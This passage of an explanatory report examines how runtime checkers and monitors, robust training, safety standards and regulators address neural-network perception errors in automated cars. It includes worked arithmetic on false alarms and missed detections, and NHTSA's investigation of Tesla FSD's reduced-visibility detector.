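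The argument is weaker if the checker and the network can fail for the same reason. Suppose the checker normally misses one dangerous path in 1,000, but 5% of dangerous paths result from a sensor fault that also deceives the checker. Its overall miss rate is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 5.1%,

about 50 times higher. Making the checker's code more reliable would hardly change this figure. A different kind of sensor would help, provided the same fog or dirt doesn't affect both.

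The other weakness is the response to an alarm. Simplex relies on the simple controller to keep the car safe, which is much harder in traffic than on an empty road. A car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind. Jackson and colleagues also warn against handing control to an inattentive driver.

A model that produces ten plans a second will produce 36 million in 1,000 hours. Suppose 20 of them are dangerous and the checker stops 19. A false alarm rate of one in 72,000 would add 500 unnecessary stops. If one in 20 of those stops caused a crash, there would be 25 crashes, more than the 19 dangerous plans the checker stopped. In practice, alarms come in clusters, so there would be fewer separate stops, but the false alarm rate still has to be extremely low.

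Changing the information that the controller receives is a gentler response than replacing the controller, and it reduces the risk. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) present a system that learns from data which true situations could have produced a given camera estimate, then acts on the most dangerous of them. If the camera network estimates a gap of 30 m and the true gap could be anywhere from 24 to 33 m, the controller acts as if it were 24 m.

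Miao and colleagues tested the correction on simulated cruise control in various kinds of weather. It kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios where the original system became unsafe, and made the corrected drives only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the 12 failures to the learned range not containing the true situation. Another neural network produces this range, so the result is evidence from tests rather than a proof.

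### How robust training reduces interventions

Robust training can reduce how often the car has to rely on the checker, though it does not strengthen the proof about the checker. If training halved the dangerous plans in the example above from 20 to 10, the checker would make nine or ten necessary stops instead of 19, and the expected number of missed dangers would fall from 1 to 0.5. The 500 unnecessary stops would remain if they all came from the checker's errors.

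In Certified Control, the main system can also cause unnecessary stops by failing to assemble a valid certificate on a clear road. If this caused 400 of the 500 unnecessary stops, halving these failures would prevent 200 stops, far more than the nine or ten prevented by reducing dangerous plans. Training on fog, snow and low sun might therefore be worthwhile even where the checker already prevents collisions. Such training can't help when the evidence is missing, for example when other cars hide the lane lines.

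None of the studies in this section measured checker interventions before and after robust training. The choice of training method would matter, because adversarial training against small pixel changes made Lechner's steering networks crash far more often in unfamiliar conditions. A checker might turn some of those crashes into emergency stops.

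## What safety standards and regulators ask for

Waymo and NVIDIA publicly describe their own safety checks, but they choose what to disclose. Standards set out what a developer should be able to justify, and regulators can demand to see the evidence. The four standards that matter most for driving networks are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

### Four standards

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a bug in the braking software. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible harm, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. These ratings place the hazard at one of four levels, and higher levels call for stricter development methods. A neural network that runs exactly as programmed but misses a pedestrian hasn't malfunctioned under this definition.

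ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a malfunction, for example when low sun hides a vehicle from a working camera. Developers look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and reduce the risk to a level they can justify. They also have to search for hazardous situations that nobody has thought of. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, such as stickers on traffic signs, which fall under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434.

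Both standards fit neural networks poorly. Aslam and colleagues point out that the standards assume complete, well-defined requirements, which nobody can write for a network that takes pixels as input. Ghalan and colleagues add that the end-to-end networks that drive best are the hardest to break down into the separate failure modes that the standards assume.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard but must later revise, withdraw or convert into a full standard. UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its central requirement is a safety case, which someone independent of the developers must assess.

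| Standard | Training | Analysis of the trained network | Checks during driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Nothing specific to neural networks | Reviews, analysis and tests designed for conventional software | Mechanisms that detect faults and bring the car to a safe state |
| ISO 21448 | Limited guidance on machine learning | Analysis and tests of conditions that trigger hazards | Restricting the function at its limits, and monitoring after release |
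| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for datasets and their upkeep | Safety analysis and testing adapted to AI | Safeguards around the network, and monitoring in use |
| UL 4600 | An argument that the data and training are adequate | An argument, with evidence, that the network performs well enough | Measurements that reveal when an assumption in the safety case is false |

None of the four documents requires a formal proof about a neural network. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software at its two strictest levels, but engineers may choose other methods. The other three allow a proof as one kind of evidence. None of them sets a minimum certified accuracy, a value of ε or a maximum false alarm rate, so developers have to choose these figures themselves and defend the choice.

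### How a safety case would use each layer

Suppose a developer claims that a car will rarely act on a perception error in low sun without raising an alarm. Robust training is a reason to expect few errors, but the evidence comes from testing the network on images not used in training. A proof can rule out one type of error on a defined set of images, but the developer then has to argue that real low-sun images belong to that set. Tests of the monitor are the evidence that it raises an alarm for most of the remaining errors.

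A developer can multiply the failure rates of the network and the monitor only if their failures are independent. If the network misses a vehicle in 1% of low-sun scenes and the monitor raises no alarm in 10% of them, independence would make the chance of both 0.1%. Without evidence of independence, the developer can claim only that the chance is at most 1%, which the network achieves without any monitor. A better approach is to collect scenes in which the network fails and count how often the monitor raises no alarm.

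ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a strict safety requirement between two components and develop each to a lower safety integrity level, but only if they show that the components are sufficiently independent.

A shared dataset makes independence hard to show. In the Audi study, the same training images shaped the network, the set used in the proof and the monitor's limits. Wrong labels in such a dataset are more dangerous than missing scenes, since a monitor built from daytime images should at least raise an alarm at night. Suppose glare hides the vehicle ahead in some images, so the people labelling them mark the road as empty and the network learns to give the same answer. Leaving misclassified images out of the monitor doesn't remove these, because the network's answer matches the label. The monitor therefore treats glare as normal, and the proof's set includes the same images. Tests on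 images from the same collection would also score "empty road" as correct.

A radar or lidar recording could expose the mistake, since neither depends on what a person can see in the image. Developers can also accidentally use the same code for bound propagation in both certified training and the verifier, and then one bug can affect both.

The Clausthal design of Aslam and colleagues is only partly independent in this sense. Its rule-based fallback program doesn't depend on the training data, but the anomaly monitor that triggers the switch to it does, so the fallback won't take over if the monitor misses an anomaly.

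### UN and EU rules

In Europe and many other countries, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, often under UN regulations. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations was due to vote in June 2026 on a regulation for automated driving systems, which drive without constant human supervision. A new UN regulation takes effect at least six months after adoption, so this one could not be in force before about the start of 2027. A companion text is for countries outside the approval treaty, such as the United States and China.

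Under the draft, the manufacturer must run a safety management system and submit a safety case. Authorities audit both and check the claims with track and road tests. After sale, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report safety problems. Like UL 4600, the draft relies on a justified argument and does not require a formal proof.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under vehicle-approval law, including those on training data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Carmakers will therefore face these requirements only through later vehicle rules.

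Driver assistance comes under different rules because a person still supervises. The best-known example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver remains responsible. Eight EU countries have approved it, according to the enthusiast site Teslarati in *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026), and an EU-wide vote planned for October 6 has moved to December at the earliest.

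### The investigation of Tesla's FSD

The United States does not require vehicles to be approved before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate a suspected defect afterwards. One of its investigations concerns a runtime monitor.

In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. In October 2024, after four crash reports, NHTSA opened an investigation into how FSD performs in reduced visibility. The first stage of the investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

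On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, the number equipped with FSD rather than the number found to be faulty. Electrek (2026) describes this stage as the last before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall. The case was still at this stage in mid-October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

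NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and lists six more recent incidents for review. The published statements differ in how firmly anyone has established them:

| Statement | Made by | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Nine crashes happened in reduced visibility, one of them fatal | NHTSA | A count from crash reports, the media and Tesla |
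| In the crashes reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn until immediately before impact | NHTSA | An initial finding |
| The detector, including its updated version, fails to recognise poor visibility or warn appropriately | NHTSA | A concern, still an "alleged defect" in July 2026 |
| Other crashes may be missing from the count | NHTSA | A belief based on gaps in Tesla's data and labels |
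| An update to the detector may have affected three of the nine crashes | Tesla | Tesla's own analysis |
| "Direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras | Tesla | A public claim, for which NHTSA has requested the tests |

Tesla began developing the update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes, but did not claim that it would have prevented them. Its analysis implies that the other six would have happened anyway. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

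NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses in which the system either did not recognise the poor visibility or did not warn the driver in time. In each of them, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A monitor is meant to prevent this combination of an error and no useful alarm. FSD relies entirely on cameras to view the road, so a condition that hides a vehicle may also make it harder for the system to detect a problem. A badly overexposed image should be easy to flag, but thin dust is harder because the image can look normal except for the missing vehicle.

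Most of Tesla's reply is not public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) covers its internal analysis of FSD's effectiveness and argues that disclosure would help competitors. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response is entirely confidential, and Tesla requested the same treatment for data on eight incidents in March 2026. Outsiders therefore can't check the claim about the three crashes.

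NHTSA sent Tesla 24 more requests in July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One is for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers concluded. Tesla had until August 12 to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including the one about this document.

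### Why missed detections need their own evidence

A car can record every alarm, and engineers can review the recordings to see which alarms were false. A missed detection leaves no alarm to review. Suppose testers label 100,000 short video clips, of which 500 show a seriously degraded view:

| Invented counts | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded view | 200 | 300 |
| Clear view | 300 | 99,200 |

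The monitor is right on 99.4% of the clips but misses 60% of the degraded ones. An engineer who reviewed only the 500 alarms would conclude that too many were false and might raise the threshold. If that removed 200 false alarms and 80 correct ones, the monitor's accuracy would rise to 99.5%, but it would miss 76% of the degraded clips. To find the misses, someone has to label clips without alarms, and only about one in 330 of those shows a degraded view.

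NHTSA has asked for the alarm threshold and the counts needed to detect this problem in two versions of Tesla's detector, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The counts cover correct alarms, false alarms, missed detections and cases where the detector correctly raised no alarm. NHTSA also asks which changes since April 2023 reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes increased missed detections.

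NHTSA also asks for the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test data. An overall miss rate can hide a weakness in a rare condition. If the test data contain only 20 dust clips and the monitor catches all of them, its true miss rate for dust could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. NHTSA doesn't specifically ask for a formal proof, but its request for all relevant analyses and evaluations would include one if it existed.

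An alarm can also be correct but too late. At 110 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 112 m to stop, so an alarm for a stationary vehicle ahead has to come at least 3.7 seconds before the car would reach it at that speed. If the alarm comes only one second before, the clip still counts as a correct detection in the table. NHTSA therefore also wants to know how much time passes between a condition coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert, and the system switching off.

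The driver then has to notice the alert. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked what led to the change and whether Tesla studied how it affects drivers' ability to respond. Counts of detections don't measure whether drivers notice the alert or respond to it.

### Why test mileage is not enough

A developer who wanted to avoid these questions by relying on the accident record alone would need to drive billions of test kilometres. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that, on a motorway where human drivers have one fatal accident per 662 million km, it would take about 6.62 billion km to show an improvement at the 5% significance level.

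Over that distance, human drivers would have ten fatal accidents on average. Suppose the automated cars have four. If they were no safer than human drivers, they would have four or fewer only about 3% of the time, so the result would count as evidence of an improvement. Five would not, because cars no safer than human drivers would have five or fewer about 7% of the time. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would pass this test only 44% of the time. The figure of 275 million miles in the previous section is much lower because it assumes no fatalities at all and a higher death rate among human drivers.

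A thousand test cars each driving 100,000 km a year would need 66 years to cover 6.62 billion km. Tesla has stated that its global fleet of customers' cars drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, which would cover the distance in 20 days. Tesla concluded that FSD "can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter", and NHTSA has asked whether this is accurate.

The distance driven by Tesla's fleet doesn't show that its FSD software is safe. The total includes driving without FSD, so NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode. Even the miles with FSD engaged reflect the software and a supervising driver together. If the software misses a vehicle and the driver brakes in time, the accident record may not show the mistake. It is also unclear how much of the earlier mileage still counts after each software update. Judging safety from mileage requires an accurate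 crash count too, and NHTSA suspects that some crashes are missing.

The same caution applies to Tesla's claim, reported by Teslarati, that FSD was 4.1 times less likely to crash than manual driving over 100 million km in Europe. Crashes are common enough that we may be able to learn something about crash rates from this distance. But at one fatal accident per 662 million km, human drivers would average only 0.15 fatal accidents over it, so even if FSD had none, that would be almost no evidence about its risk of fatal accidents.

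Total distance driven is least informative about rare conditions. If dense fog, strong glare and thick dust made up 0.1% of all driving, they would account for 6.62 million of 6.62 billion km. Human drivers would be expected to have 0.01 fatal accidents over that distance at the average rate, or 0.1 if these conditions were ten times as dangerous. Testers can learn more about the monitor from a few thousand independent, labelled scenes in each condition. If it misses none of them, they can conclude that its miss rate in that condition is at most about 0.1%.
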